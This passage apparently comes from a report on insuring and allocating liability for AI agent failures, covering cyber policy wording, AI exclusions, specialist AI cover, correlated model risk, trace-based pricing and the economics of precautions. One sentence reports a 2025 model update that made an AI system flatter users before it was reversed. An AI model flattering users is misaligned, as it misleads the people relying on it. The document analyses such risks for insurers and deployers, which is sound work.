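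When two policies cover the same loss, the insurers may argue over who pays first. Coalition's insurers pay for most losses only after any other valid insurance has paid, though they pay first for breach response. If the crime insurer's policy also requires other insurance to pay first, each insurer can insist that the other go first while the policyholder waits.

Much of this cover is silent, meaning the policy neither names AI nor excludes it. According to Rosanes, a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may be in conventional policies. The company certifies and insures agents, so it has a commercial interest in making ordinary cover look unreliable, but insurers' own uncertainty supports the general point. Some insurers have begun to add AI exclusions to professional and directors' policies, which could remove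 the alternatives to a cyber claim.

### When an insurer can pay a fine

Coalition covers regulatory penalties "to the extent insurable under applicable law". Many legal systems do not let wrongdoers insure against punishment, because a fine may not deter anyone if an insurer pays it.

English law is unsettled on whether companies can insure against data-protection fines. In *Safeway Stores v Twigger* (2010), the Court of Appeal stopped a supermarket company from recovering a competition-law penalty from the directors and employees it blamed. Lawyers often apply the same reasoning to insurance, at least where the company was seriously at fault. Britain's financial regulator bans firms from insuring against the fines it imposes. In 2018 the law firm DLA Piper and the broker Aon surveyed 30 European countries and found only two, Finland and Norway, where companies could probably insure against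 GDPR fines.

Insurance for GDPR fines is harder to defend because the GDPR allows fines only where the company was at fault. A negligent company has a better case for cover than a deliberate offender, but it would be unwise to count on being covered.

American states differ on whether insurance can cover a penalty. PLF's wording applies the law of whichever relevant place most favours covering it, but a court in a stricter state might refuse to follow that clause.

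Defence costs are easier to insure than fines. Under Coalition's policy, the travel company could claim the cost of lawyers to represent it before the ICO, even if it had to pay the fine itself. Neither Coalition nor PLF covers the cost of improving security afterwards, so a company under an FTC order would have to fund the required security programme itself, for up to 20 years.

### Wrong answers on the application

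Insurers base their prices partly on what customers say about their own security. In *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, Zorz (2026) interviews David Halbreich, a Reed Smith lawyer who represents policyholders. Insurers now ask for evidence of how a company governs its AI, including whether people supervise it. Halbreich warns that an insurer can treat the answers as binding promises (warranties) and deny a claim if they prove untrue.

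In the UK, the Insurance Act 2015 requires a business to give a fair presentation of the risk, and Coalition's policy sets out what happens otherwise. If the customer misled the insurer deliberately or recklessly, the insurer can cancel the policy from the start and keep the premium. If the mistake was less serious but the insurer would never have offered cover, it can cancel and return the premium. If it would have charged more, it can reduce the payment:

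payment = claim × (premium charged ÷ premium it would have charged)

Suppose the travel company honestly but wrongly told the insurer that an employee approved every bulk email. It paid a $40,000 premium, but the insurer would have charged $60,000 had it known the facts. A $3 million payment would then fall to $3 million × (40,000 ÷ 60,000) = $2 million.

In many US states, an insurer can cancel a policy over an important misstatement even if it was innocent. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer hit by ransomware, alleging that the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The manufacturer soon agreed to the cancellation.

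This kind of mistake is easy to make with agents because a true answer can become false within days. An employee may switch off an approval step to save time without knowing that the company described it to an insurer. Under Coalition's terms, the duty applies when the policy begins, changes or renews, so a later switch does not make the original answer false, but giving the same answer on the renewal form would be a false statement.

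### Recovering the money from the vendor

After paying a claim, an insurer can take over the policyholder's right to sue whoever caused the loss. This is called subrogation, and in principle it shifts the cost to the company at fault. If the travel company's insurer paid $3 million for a breach caused by a flaw in the agent, it could sue the vendor in the travel company's name.

But the insurer gets only the rights its customer had. The vendor's contract caps its liability at $100,000, so the insurer can recover no more than that, and may receive less. In *Lord Napier and Ettrick v Hunter* (1993), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that money recovered this way goes first to cover the policyholder's losses above the policy limit. The travel company has $900,000 of such losses, so it would take the whole $100,000. Many American states also put the policyholder first, unless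 the policy says otherwise.

Coalition also accepts a customer's waiver of these rights if the customer agreed to it in a written contract before the incident. After the incident, the customer may not damage the insurer's position without the insurer's consent. If the vendor offered the travel company six months of free service after a breach in exchange for dropping all claims, the company would need its insurer's consent to accept.

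Ordinary contract caps on a vendor's liability therefore give the insurer little reason to pursue the vendor, unless the insurer can prove something like gross negligence that defeats the cap. The GDPR right to recover the vendor's share of customers' compensation may be another exception.

An insurer has more to gain from suing after a break-in, when the victim has no contract with the company that ran the agent. If a victim in Hugging Face's position had insurance, its insurer could sue the operator to recover everything it had paid. The insurer would face the same obstacles as the victim, including the economic loss rule and the need to prove intent under the anti-hacking law, but it could afford years of litigation more easily than most victims.

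## Exclusions, specialist AI policies and the price of cover

According to the American law firm Fenwick, insurers are now ending silent cover for AI, either by explicitly covering AI losses, known as affirmative cover, or, more commonly, by excluding them.

Most insurers have done neither. They were the largest group in a RAND study of the policy forms that insurers file with American state regulators, which Hinton (2026) summarises in *RAND Read The Filings*. RAND thinks a policy that is silent on AI may still pay out, but that a dispute is more likely. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) says silence also causes problems for insurers, because an insurer that does not separate AI claims from others cannot see how much AI risk it holds or learn what to charge for it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells affirmative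 cover, and his co-authors include staff of insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The Verisk forms for general liability

The best-known exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. ISO writes standard forms that insurers can adopt, change or ignore. Its three AI forms date from January 2026 and attach to liability policies that cover businesses if they injure someone or damage property.

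| Form | Policy it attaches to | Losses it excludes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

Under CG 40 48, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the insurance does not cover personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. The office's CG 35 08 form contains the same phrase. Many American courts read this wording as requiring only a loose causal link, so the exclusion might apply even if an employee had approved what the AI wrote.

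*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big I, a trade association of insurance agents, gives the definition of generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can "create content or responses", including text and code. The definition covers agents because they run on language models, although it was plainly written with chatbots and image generators in mind.

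These forms matter less for data leaks than for other AI losses because many general liability policies would not pay for a leak anyway. ISO has offered insurers a separate exclusion for data breaches since 2014. Under a policy without that exclusion, the travel company could argue that the leak counts as "personal and advertising injury", which includes publishing material that violates someone's privacy. A federal appeals court accepted that argument in *Travelers v. Portal Healthcare* (2016) and made a general liability insurer defend a company that had left patients' records open on the internet.

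Nobody knows how many insurers use ISO's three AI forms. RAND found no figures for them, although ISO's forms in general appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin describes a growing number of filings with state regulators. A filing lets an insurer use a form, but the insurer may not have added it to any customer's policy.

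### Broader exclusions, and whether they reach cyber policies

W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, wrote a much wider exclusion. It removes cover for claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. It also excludes claims over statements about AI, violations of laws on AI, and demands to investigate or monitor AI risks, according to Policyholder Pulse, a law firm's blog. Berkley intends it for directors' and officers' policies, professional liability policies, and policies for people who run employee benefit plans.

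An exclusion in a vendor's professional liability policy can also hurt the deployer. Suppose the travel company has negotiated a $3 million liability cap with its vendor in place of the standard $100,000. A small vendor would probably rely on its professional insurance to pay that much. If the policy contains Berkley's wording, the insurer owes nothing for a claim about an AI agent, and the travel company can recover only what the vendor can pay from its own assets. A customer that negotiates a higher cap should therefore also ask to see the vendor's policy.

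Rough Notes' *AI Exclusions* names AIG, Berkley, Chubb, Great American and QBE as insurers that have developed wording to restrict AI claims. An insurer can exclude AI from one kind of policy and cover it in another, and QBE's cyber policies still cover conventional incidents involving AI. Rosanes reports research by the broker Willis that professional liability insurers moved away from policies that don't mention AI during 2025, some towards explicit cover and others towards absolute exclusions. DAC Beachcroft's *AI and Policy Wordings* (2026), a presentation to the Lloyd's Market Association, included an absolute exclusion and AI questions for application forms on its agenda.

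Insurers have mostly not added AI exclusions to cyber policies so far. Big I's *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* finds sweeping exclusions in management, professional and crime policies but not in cyber ones. But Jenny Soubra of Verisk told Reuters, in the story Claims Journal ran, that some insurers are discussing exclusions for events in which a single AI model contributes to losses at many organisations. Under such an exclusion, the travel company could still claim if its own agent alone leaked the passports, but it might get nothing if a faulty model update made hundreds of companies' agents leak in the same week.

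In an interview with Hinton (2026) in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Erin Kenneally says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Her company aims to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI risk, so she has a commercial interest in the problem, but the filings support her claim.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers now regulate AI "by withdrawal", since many businesses cannot undertake activities they cannot insure. It cites a finding that generative AI fails three of the industry's nine standard tests of insurability and strains five more. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that such fears will prove exaggerated. They expect insurance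 that explicitly covers AI to grow from almost nothing, as cyber insurance did.

Cyber insurance is a less reassuring precedent than it seems because it pays only 28% of the loss in the average breach at an insured company, according to Trout and colleagues. On a $5 million loss, the payout would be $1.4 million.

### What the specialist policies pay for

Some AI insurance covers only poor performance. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold this kind since 2018. A vendor promises its customers a level of accuracy, and Munich Re covers what the vendor owes them if the model falls short. Armilla, a Canadian company that arranges AI cover through Lloyd's of London, launched its policy in 2025 with the example of a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% in testing to 85% later.

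A guarantee like that is of little use after a leak. The travel company's agent could send 99.9% of its emails to the right person, well above any promised level, and still send 100,000 passports to a stranger in a single email.

Newer policies are broader, and Trout and colleagues expect pure performance guarantees to become a shrinking part of the market.

| Product | Buyer | What it pays for | The travel company's leak |
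| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performance guarantee | Usually the vendor | Accuracy below the promised level | Not covered |
| Munich Re's wider cover | Deployers and companies that build AI | Own losses and outsiders' claims over poor performance, false output, bias, privacy, copyright or harmful content | Covered if the policy includes privacy |
| Standalone AI policies, a type Armilla and AIUC sell | Vendors and deployers | Typically false output, data leakage, copyright claims and damage to reputation | Covered if the policy names data leakage |
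| AXA XL's endorsement | Companies building their own AI applications | Poisoned training data, training data used without rights, violations of the EU's AI Act | Outside the endorsement, though the policy it amends may pay |
| Coalition's endorsement | Cyber policyholders | Security failures caused by AI, and fraudulent payment instructions | Probably covered by the main policy's data-breach section |

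CFC, a London insurer, instead adds AI wording to its ordinary cyber and professional policies. The highest limit Trout and colleagues found for a standalone policy was $50 million. That is ten times the travel company's loss, but they think the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times more.

Specialist insurers usually want to test a system before they cover it. AIUC has its own standard for agents, AIUC-1, which requires minimum scores on standardised tests, repeated every quarter. Trout and colleagues recommend a similar process for the whole industry. An auditor would first check the agent's technical safeguards, the company's plans for handling incidents and its legal policies. The company would have time to fix any problems the auditor found before a second round, and the full audit would be repeated each year.

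They also suggest asking whether applicants know the "rule of two". An agent should have at most two of these three powers:

- processing material from untrusted sources
- reading non-public data
- communicating externally or making important internal changes

The travel company's agent has all three, since it reads strangers' emails, opens customer records and sends replies. A careful underwriter would probably ask the company to remove one, for example by having a person approve any email with an attachment. AIUC's position is slightly awkward because it earns money both from insuring agents and from a standard that other insurers might require.

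Passing the tests does not guarantee payment. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying model, including false output, because one bad model could affect every customer at once. But a deployer might buy the policy to cover a leak caused by the model choosing the wrong address. The insurer would blame the model, and the travel company would blame its own settings, because the exclusion would not then apply. Trout and colleagues concede that without proper logs it is often impossible to tell which was at fault.

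### Too few claims and a moving target

Insurers normally price a policy from similar customers' past claims. Hardly any public claims involve agents, and the other records are a poor substitute. Of 249 generative AI lawsuits that RAND examined, 150 concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models. Of 713 public incidents, 599 involved misinformation or deepfakes. Companies' own records have gaps too. Hinton cites Allianz as saying that employees often use AI tools without approval, and that nobody can then trace the tool's part in a loss.

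AI incidents also seem to be getting less frequent relative to use, but more severe. Trout and colleagues estimate that recorded incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use of AI grew about 4.5 times a year. At those rates, incidents per unit of use would have fallen by 80% over two years ((2 ÷ 4.5)² = 0.20), though they warn that the data are too noisy to support strong conclusions. The largest disputes have grown from one passenger's refund at Air Canada to a claim for at least $110 million against Google over false statements in its AI search summaries.

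A policy usually lasts a year, and the agent it covers can change substantially in that time. The length of the tasks agents can finish alone has been doubling about every four months, and at that rate it would be eight times longer by renewal. Developers also change models without asking the insurer. In 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users, then reversed the update about a week later.

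Trout and colleagues propose using tests to make up for missing claims data. Performance tests would estimate how often an agent fails in normal use, and red teaming, in which testers attack the system, would show how bad a failure could get. This is sensible, but measuring rare failures takes a very large number of tests. If an agent makes no mistakes in 10,000 runs, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. An agent that sends 500,000 emails a year could still misdirect up to 150.

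### 1,000 separate risks and 1,000 that share a model

Insurance works because customers do not normally all have losses in the same year. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance a year of a $5 million loss. The expected annual total is 1,000 × 0.01 × $5 million = $50 million.

If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see twenty. If all 1,000 agents run on one model and every loss comes from a flaw in it, there are no claims in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 companies claim in the other year. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve. The table assumes that the insurer must be able to pay claims in all but the worst year in 200, which is roughly the European rule, and that investors want a return of 5% a year on the extra capital.

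| | Independent losses | One shared flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss per year | $50 million | $50 million |
| Loss the insurer must be able to pay | $95 million | $5 billion |
| Capital needed beyond expected losses | $45 million | $4.95 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $2.25 million | $247.5 million |
| Price per customer, before expenses and profit | $52,250 | $297,500 |

The travel company pays $100,000 a year for its agent. In the second case, insuring it would cost almost three times that.

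Real risks fall between these extremes, since many leaks come from one customer's own settings. But three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply over 80% of the market for models that businesses build on. The shared weakness can also be in the vendor's product, such as a flaw researchers found in Salesforce's Agentforce that could have exposed customer records at every company using it. Trout and colleagues point out that many vendors keep a second developer's model ready in case the first fails. This helps with an outage, but it cannot recover data the first model has already leaked.

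Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, show why adding customers does not solve this. Let q be the yearly chance of a common failure. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches:

q × (1 − q) × (average loss in a common failure − average loss otherwise)²

The formula does not include the number of customers, so with q = 1% and a $5 million loss, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) stays near $500,000 per customer however many the insurer signs up. If customers' losses were independent, it would be about $16,000 with 1,000 customers, and it would keep falling as more joined.

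### Pricing from a record of what the agent did

Xu and colleagues also propose a way to set the price for each customer, which they call trace-economic underwriting. A trace is the log of an agent's actions during a task. An insurer would need the type of task, traces from similar tasks, and the customer's circumstances, including the value of what the agent can damage.

Software first sorts each action in the trace into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message or deleting. It then scores the action on five features: how irreversible it is (α), how much it affects (β), how uncertain the agent was (γ), when in the task it happened (δ), and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused the harm (ε). The action's risk is:

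r = α × (w₁σ(β) + w₂γ + w₃δ + w₄ε)

The weights w depend on the type of work, and σ maps a number to the range from 0 to 1. α multiplies everything else, so an action that changes nothing scores zero.

One of their examples is a coding agent that repairs a date error and then updates a company's live database, with $29,200 at stake. Eight of its ten actions score zero, and the database update scores 0.62. The calculation then runs as follows:

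- The task's score gives 60% weight to the average action (0.070) and 40% to the riskiest part (0.621), which comes to 0.29.
- A standard curve converts 0.29 into a 22.1% chance of failure.
- The expected loss is 0.221 × $29,200 = $6,453.
- The premium is 1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 = $12,324, where $18,327 is roughly the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

For an actual policy, the method also subtracts the deductible, applies the limit and reduces the figure if the cause would be hard to prove. No sensible customer would pay $12,324 to insure a $29,200 risk, but the warning that comes with the price is useful because the system can stop before the database update and ask a person to check it.

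Xu and colleagues tested the pricing on 25,000 simulated tasks. When an insurer charged every customer the same price, that price was wrong by $17,700 per task on average. Pricing from traces cut the error to $569. The flat price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task. In the simulation those customers left, which pushed the price up for everyone else.

The $569 figure deserves little weight. The researchers generated the simulated traces from each task's true chance of failure, plus some noise, so it is not surprising that they predicted failure well. The score was much weaker on 5,000 real coding traces. Given one failed and one successful task, it ranked the failed one as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

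On 1,000 real coding traces, Xu and colleagues found that stopping risky actions for review cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to about $3,100, with a review in 18.8% of tasks. Stopping every action of a dangerous type, such as any deletion, required more reviews (25.7%) and left a larger loss of about $5,000. The dollar amounts came from the researchers' own rules, not from insurance claims. An expert review left 295 of 300 of these amounts unchanged, but the researchers say this supports the logic behind the amounts and not their size.

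Better prices did not keep the simulated insurer solvent either. With the same allowance for extreme losses as in the database example, premiums covered claims and costs only 23.8% of the time. A larger allowance raised this to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the cover.

The method would also need changes before it could price data leaks. It gives reading a score of zero, yet unauthorised reading is a personal data breach under the GDPR. Sending an email scores 0.80 for irreversibility whether it contains one passport or 100,000. With the weights for customer support, the difference in scale can raise the action's score by at most 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the insurer would have to account for scale when estimating the loss. A support agent's traces are also full of customers' personal data, so sending them to an insurer creates another place the data can leak from.

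Xu and colleagues limit the method to agents with a defined job and fixed permissions. A general-purpose assistant's tasks vary too much for its past behavior to be a good guide to how it will handle the next one.

### Shared data and a public backstop

No single insurer has seen enough agent failures to price them well, so Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a common database of incidents and near misses. Governments would require companies to disclose severe incidents and run a voluntary, anonymous reporting system for the rest, modelled on NASA's for aviation. Trout and colleagues cite the malpractice insurers who pooled claims about anaesthesia and gave discounts of 15% to 25% to doctors who adopted the resulting safety practices.

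Insurers have a commercial reason not to share data, because private data lets them price risks that their competitors cannot. Cyber insurers did not form a major data-sharing partnership until 2021. Trout and colleagues argue that AI data goes out of date within months, so keeping it private brings little advantage. But this weakens their proposal to pool data, since pooled data would age just as fast. Records of how failures happened would probably stay useful longer than records of how often they happened.

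Reviewers of the proposal also warned that, because agents are used in so many industries, a reporting form detailed enough to be useful could be a heavy burden on deployers. Companies may also fear that a report will become evidence against them. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that insurers have sometimes helped customers bury damaging information to avoid lawsuits, so they think voluntary reporting will not be enough.

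One proposal for the largest disasters is a public backstop, a government promise to pay losses above a set amount. It is based on the American scheme for nuclear accidents, in which insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government comes last. For AI, the middle layer could be a mutual, an insurer that the leading developers own together. Each developer would then have a financial reason to watch the others' safety practices.

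The main objection is moral hazard, because a developer that expects taxpayers to cover the worst outcomes has less reason to spend money on preventing them. Trout and colleagues cite evidence of this effect in America's terrorism insurance programme. They reply that governments already rescue important industries after disasters, and that promising help in advance lets the government charge premiums and require security measures in return. That answers the objection only if the government does both, and the terrorism programme, which they describe as a straight subsidy, shows that it may not.

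The proposal's supporters also stand to gain from it, since a backstop would protect insurers and developers from their largest losses. The proposal gets only weak support from their estimate that good AI insurance is worth about $200 billion to the American economy over ten years. AIUC got that figure by adjusting a national "AI preparedness" score in an International Monetary Fund model and assuming that insurance would account for the change.

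A government backstop would do little for ordinary data breaches. Trout and colleagues think private insurers can absorb catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars and want the government to step in mainly for losses above about $50 billion. Even if one flawed model caused 1,000 leaks of $5 million each, the total would be only $5 billion. Private insurers and reinsurers would have to cover that, or exclude it and leave deployers to pay.

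## How the split of losses changes spending on safety

A company deciding whether to pay for a precaution compares its cost with the part of the loss the company expects to bear. If contracts or insurance shift most of the loss to others, the company may skip a precaution that would have been well worth the money.

### Precautions by both companies

Economists study this with a model of accidents that two parties can each help to prevent, such as a collision between a driver and a cyclist. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, looks for the legal rule with the lowest total cost, not the one with the fewest accidents:

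total cost = x + y + p(x, y) × L

The developer of an AI agent spends x on precautions, and the deployer spends y. A breach causes a loss L and has probability p(x, y), which falls as either company spends more. The Hand test in negligence law compares the cost of one precaution at a time with the reduction it brings in the expected loss, p(x, y)L.

Suppose that a single developer trains the model and sells the agent directly to the travel company for $60,000 a year, so that the case involves only two parties. The developer could spend $10,000 a year per customer to train and test the agent more thoroughly, so that it confuses recipients less often. The travel company could spend $30,000 a year to restrict the agent's access to records and have an employee check bulk emails. The chance of a $5 million breach is 4% a year if neither party takes these precautions, 2% if only one does and 1%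 if both do. These figures, and those calculated from them below, are illustrative.

| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Chance of a breach | Expected loss | Total cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | $0 | 4% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Developer only | $10,000 | 2% | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| Deployer only | $30,000 | 2% | $100,000 | $130,000 |
| Both | $40,000 | 1% | $50,000 | $90,000 |

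The best result is for both companies to take precautions, but making the developer pay for every breach in full would prevent it. The travel company would gain nothing from its own $30,000 precaution and would not take it, so the total would be $110,000. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi's well-known rule of thumb would lead to this outcome, because it puts losses on the **least-cost avoider**, the party that can prevent the accident most cheaply, which here is the developer.

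Shavell explains that the least-cost avoider principle suits accidents that either party could prevent alone. If one party can avert a loss of 100 by spending 10, and the other by spending 20, spending by both would be wasteful. He thinks the principle is misleading for most accidents, because both sides should usually take some precautions. This seems to be true of agents that handle customer records, since better training does not limit which records an agent can open, and narrower access does not make it use those records more carefully.

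### A cap of one year's fees

Now suppose the developer must pay whenever its agent leaks records, but only up to one year's fees, or $60,000. The travel company bears the other $4.94 million of the loss. These terms are more generous to the customer than the usual ones, under which it must first show that the supplier broke a promise.

If the travel company takes its precaution, the developer's precaution lowers the chance of a breach from 2% to 1%. The developer saves:

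(2% − 1%) × $60,000 = $600

The developer would have to spend $10,000 to save that $600, so it does nothing. Even if the travel company were careless, the developer would save only $1,200 and would still do nothing. The travel company has a strong reason to act, because when the developer does nothing, the travel company's own $30,000 precaution saves it (4% − 2%) × $4.94 million = $98,800 a year.

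The total is therefore $130,000, which is $40,000 more than necessary. The cap would have to be $10,000 ÷ 1% = $1 million for the developer to break even on its precaution when its customer is careful. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply Shavell's framework to model providers and deployers and reach the same general conclusion, that a party that bears none of a loss spends too little on preventing it.

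Even with the cap, the developer would take any precaution that costs less than $600 per customer, and many software fixes cost the same however many customers use them. A $10 million training programme costs $10,000 per customer with 1,000 customers but $500 with 20,000, so a developer with 20,000 customers would pay for it. Low caps should therefore discourage precautions most where a developer has few customers, or where a precaution has to be tailored to each of them.

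### A developer too small to pay

A company without enough money to pay for the harm it causes is "judgment-proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) shows that such a company treats any liability larger than its assets as if it were equal to its assets. A company with $30,000 in assets has the same reason to avoid a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one. A developer with $60,000 in assets and no liability cap would behave much like a rich developer whose liability is capped at $60,000.

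The problem is milder under a negligence rule. A strictly liable developer pays for every breach, so taking the precaution only makes payment less likely, and the developer needs $1 million in assets before the precaution is worth its $10,000 cost. A developer that is liable only if negligent can avoid liability by taking the precaution. This removes a 2% chance of losing its assets, so the precaution is worth taking once it has $500,000 in assets.

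A company can be judgment-proof in one kind of accident and not in another. A developer with $10 million and 100 customers could pay for one $5 million breach. If a bad update made every customer's agent leak data, it would owe $500 million and could pay each customer only $100,000. The developer therefore has good reason to prevent isolated mistakes but much less reason to prevent a flaw that affects every customer.

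Such a company also has less reason to insure itself. In Shavell's example, 70% of the premium for $100,000 of cover would pay for liability that the company could not have paid anyway. Governments can make insurance compulsory, but in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2005) finds that this improves care only when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and weakens the incentive to take care when they cannot. Compulsory insurance may also keep some small companies out of the market. Governments could also make a richer company liable for a poorer one's accidents, for instance a large model developer for a small vendor's. This works best if the richer company can supervise the poorer one, which a developer selling access to its model online may be unable to do.

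### Insurance that ignores the customer's care

The travel company took its precaution under the $60,000 cap because it faced a loss of almost $5 million. Insurance can remove that incentive, which is the same moral hazard that critics see in a public backstop.

Suppose that the travel company buys a policy with a $250,000 retention and a limit high enough to cover the rest of the loss. The premium is flat, meaning that it stays the same however the company manages its agent. After a breach, the insurer collects the developer's $60,000. If the developer takes no precaution, the travel company's own precaution now saves it:

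(4% − 2%) × $250,000 = $5,000

The other company will not spend $30,000 on safety to save $5,000. The developer would still save only $1,200 by acting alone, so neither company spends anything. The chance of a breach is then 4%, and the total expected cost is $200,000, more than double the lowest achievable total.

This outcome may not last, because the insurer has to charge enough to cover its payouts, which would average 4% × $4.69 million = $187,600 a year. With the company's expected payments under the retention, insurance would cost it $197,600 a year. If it went uninsured and took the precaution, it would expect to pay $128,800. Only a company that badly feared a ruinous year would buy the policy at that price. The greater danger is that the insurer assumes its customers are careful and charges $93,800. Each customer can then skip the precaution without anyone noticing, and the premium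 rises only after the claims arrive.

Shavell points out that customers may prefer partial cover for this reason. With a retention of $1.6 million, the travel company would save $32,000 a year by taking its precaution, which is just enough to make it worthwhile. An insurer that understood this could charge as little as $66,800. The company's average yearly cost would be the same $128,800 as without insurance, but its worst possible loss would fall from $4.94 million to $1.6 million. But many travel companies could not survive a $1.6 million loss either.

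### Premiums that reward care

It would be better if the insurer checked what the company does. If the fair premium fell from $187,600 to $93,800 when the travel company took its precaution, the company would save $93,800 in premiums and $5,000 in expected retention, for a total of $98,800. It would save the same amount without insurance. The company would therefore have nearly all the protection of insurance and its full incentive to be careful.

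How well insurance encourages care depends on what the insurer can observe. Shavell contrasts fire extinguishers, which an inspector can count, with workers' care in handling flammable materials, which is harder to observe. Similarly, an insurer can ask for an agent's configuration to check its permissions, and check again later, but it can less easily tell whether an employee reads emails before approving them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists other methods that insurers use against moral hazard, including monitoring customers, requiring particular safety practices and refusing claims from customers who break the policy's terms. Insurance reduces harm overall only if these methods prevent more losses than the cover itself encourages.

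A premium that reflects only the travel company's behaviour brings the total back to $130,000, since the developer still has no reason to act. The insurer would also have to charge customers less for using safer agents to give the developer a reason. If the travel company is already careful, the developer's precaution would justify a further discount of $46,900, so the company could pay more for the safer agent.

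### A price that undoes the legal rule

The idea that the customer might pay for the developer's care comes from *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960), which imagines a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbour's crops. A third steer would destroy another $3 worth. If the rancher is liable, keeping the steer costs him $3 in damages. If he isn't, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to get rid of it, so he gives up $3 by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him after his other costs. If the two men can bargain without cost, the law affects how rich each of them is, but not the size of the herd.

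The same reasoning applies to the $60,000 cap. When the travel company is careful, the developer's precaution cuts the expected loss by 1% × $5 million = $50,000. A customer that bore the whole loss would pay up to $50,000 more for an agent with the precaution, and one that could recover $60,000 after a breach would pay up to $49,400 more. The developer saves $600, so it needs only another $9,400 to cover the precaution's cost. If the fee rose from $60,000 to $80,000 under the same cap, both companies would be better off, both precautions would be in place and the total would be $90,000.

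The argument also applies if the developer has to pay for every breach in full. It would then offer a customer a discount of up to $50,000 to restrict its agent's access, and the customer would need at least $30,000 to agree. A developer can therefore defend its liability cap by arguing that a customer who values safety can pay for it.

Coase himself called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Most of these steps are easy for a developer and a deployer, who already have a contract, but checking is hard. The travel company cannot see how the developer trained the model, so the developer could charge the extra $20,000 and skip the precaution. The bargain needs to include something the travel company can verify, such as results from an independent tester.

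A flat insurance premium can also prevent the bargain. If the travel company has the $250,000 retention and takes no care, the developer's precaution saves it only $5,000 and saves the developer $1,200. The combined $6,200 is less than the precaution's $10,000 cost, so no price would suit both. The insurer would gain the most from the precaution, but it is not a party to the sale.

Even a customer who can see the precaution may not pay enough for it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies. The provider has already spent the money on safety when it negotiates its fees, so its customers can keep much of the benefit. In the travel company's case, a developer that expected to get less than about 19% of its customer's $49,400 saving would not spend the $10,000. Tsoy finds that the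 businesses would together be willing to pay for more safety than they get, but they don't pay that much when they negotiate separately.

In Tsoy's model, making the provider liable for accidents raises fees but does not change investment in safety, much as Coase would have predicted. A legal minimum level of safety does increase investment, but too strict a minimum could drive the provider out of the market. The model covers everyday errors, such as bad advice about cancelling a booking, not catastrophes. It also assumes that everyone can see how much the provider has invested, so it probably understates the problem for customers who cannot.

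### Raising the cap, but not too far

A higher cap gives the developer a reason to take its precaution even if no one inspects its training. But each dollar the developer pays is a dollar the travel company doesn't lose, so a very high cap weakens the travel company's incentive to take care. Once the developer has taken its precaution, the travel company's care costs $30,000 and reduces the chance of a breach by one percentage point. That care is worth the money only if the company bears at least $30,000 ÷ 1% = $3 million of the loss. If the travel company has no insurance, or its premiums fully reflect its care, the result depends on the cap as follows.

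| Cap on what the developer pays | Developer acts | Deployer acts | Total cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below $1 million | No | Yes | $130,000 |
| Between $1 million and $2 million | Yes | Yes | $90,000 |
| Above $2 million | Yes | No | $110,000 |

The useful range in this example is about 17 to 33 times the annual fee, far above the twelve months' fees in standard terms. Different costs and probabilities would change this range.

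A higher cap would not have to hurt the developer. With a $1.5 million cap and both companies careful, the developer's yearly cost would rise from $1,200 to $25,000, with $10,000 for the precaution and $15,000 in expected payments. If the developer raised its fee by $23,800 to cover the increase, the travel company would still be $40,000 a year better off.

The cap can also reassure a customer who cannot inspect the model. A promise to pay up to $1.5 million costs a careful developer $15,000 a year on average and a careless one $30,000. A developer that makes the promise and can afford to honour it therefore gives its customer some evidence that it is careful.

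### A negligence rule for both companies

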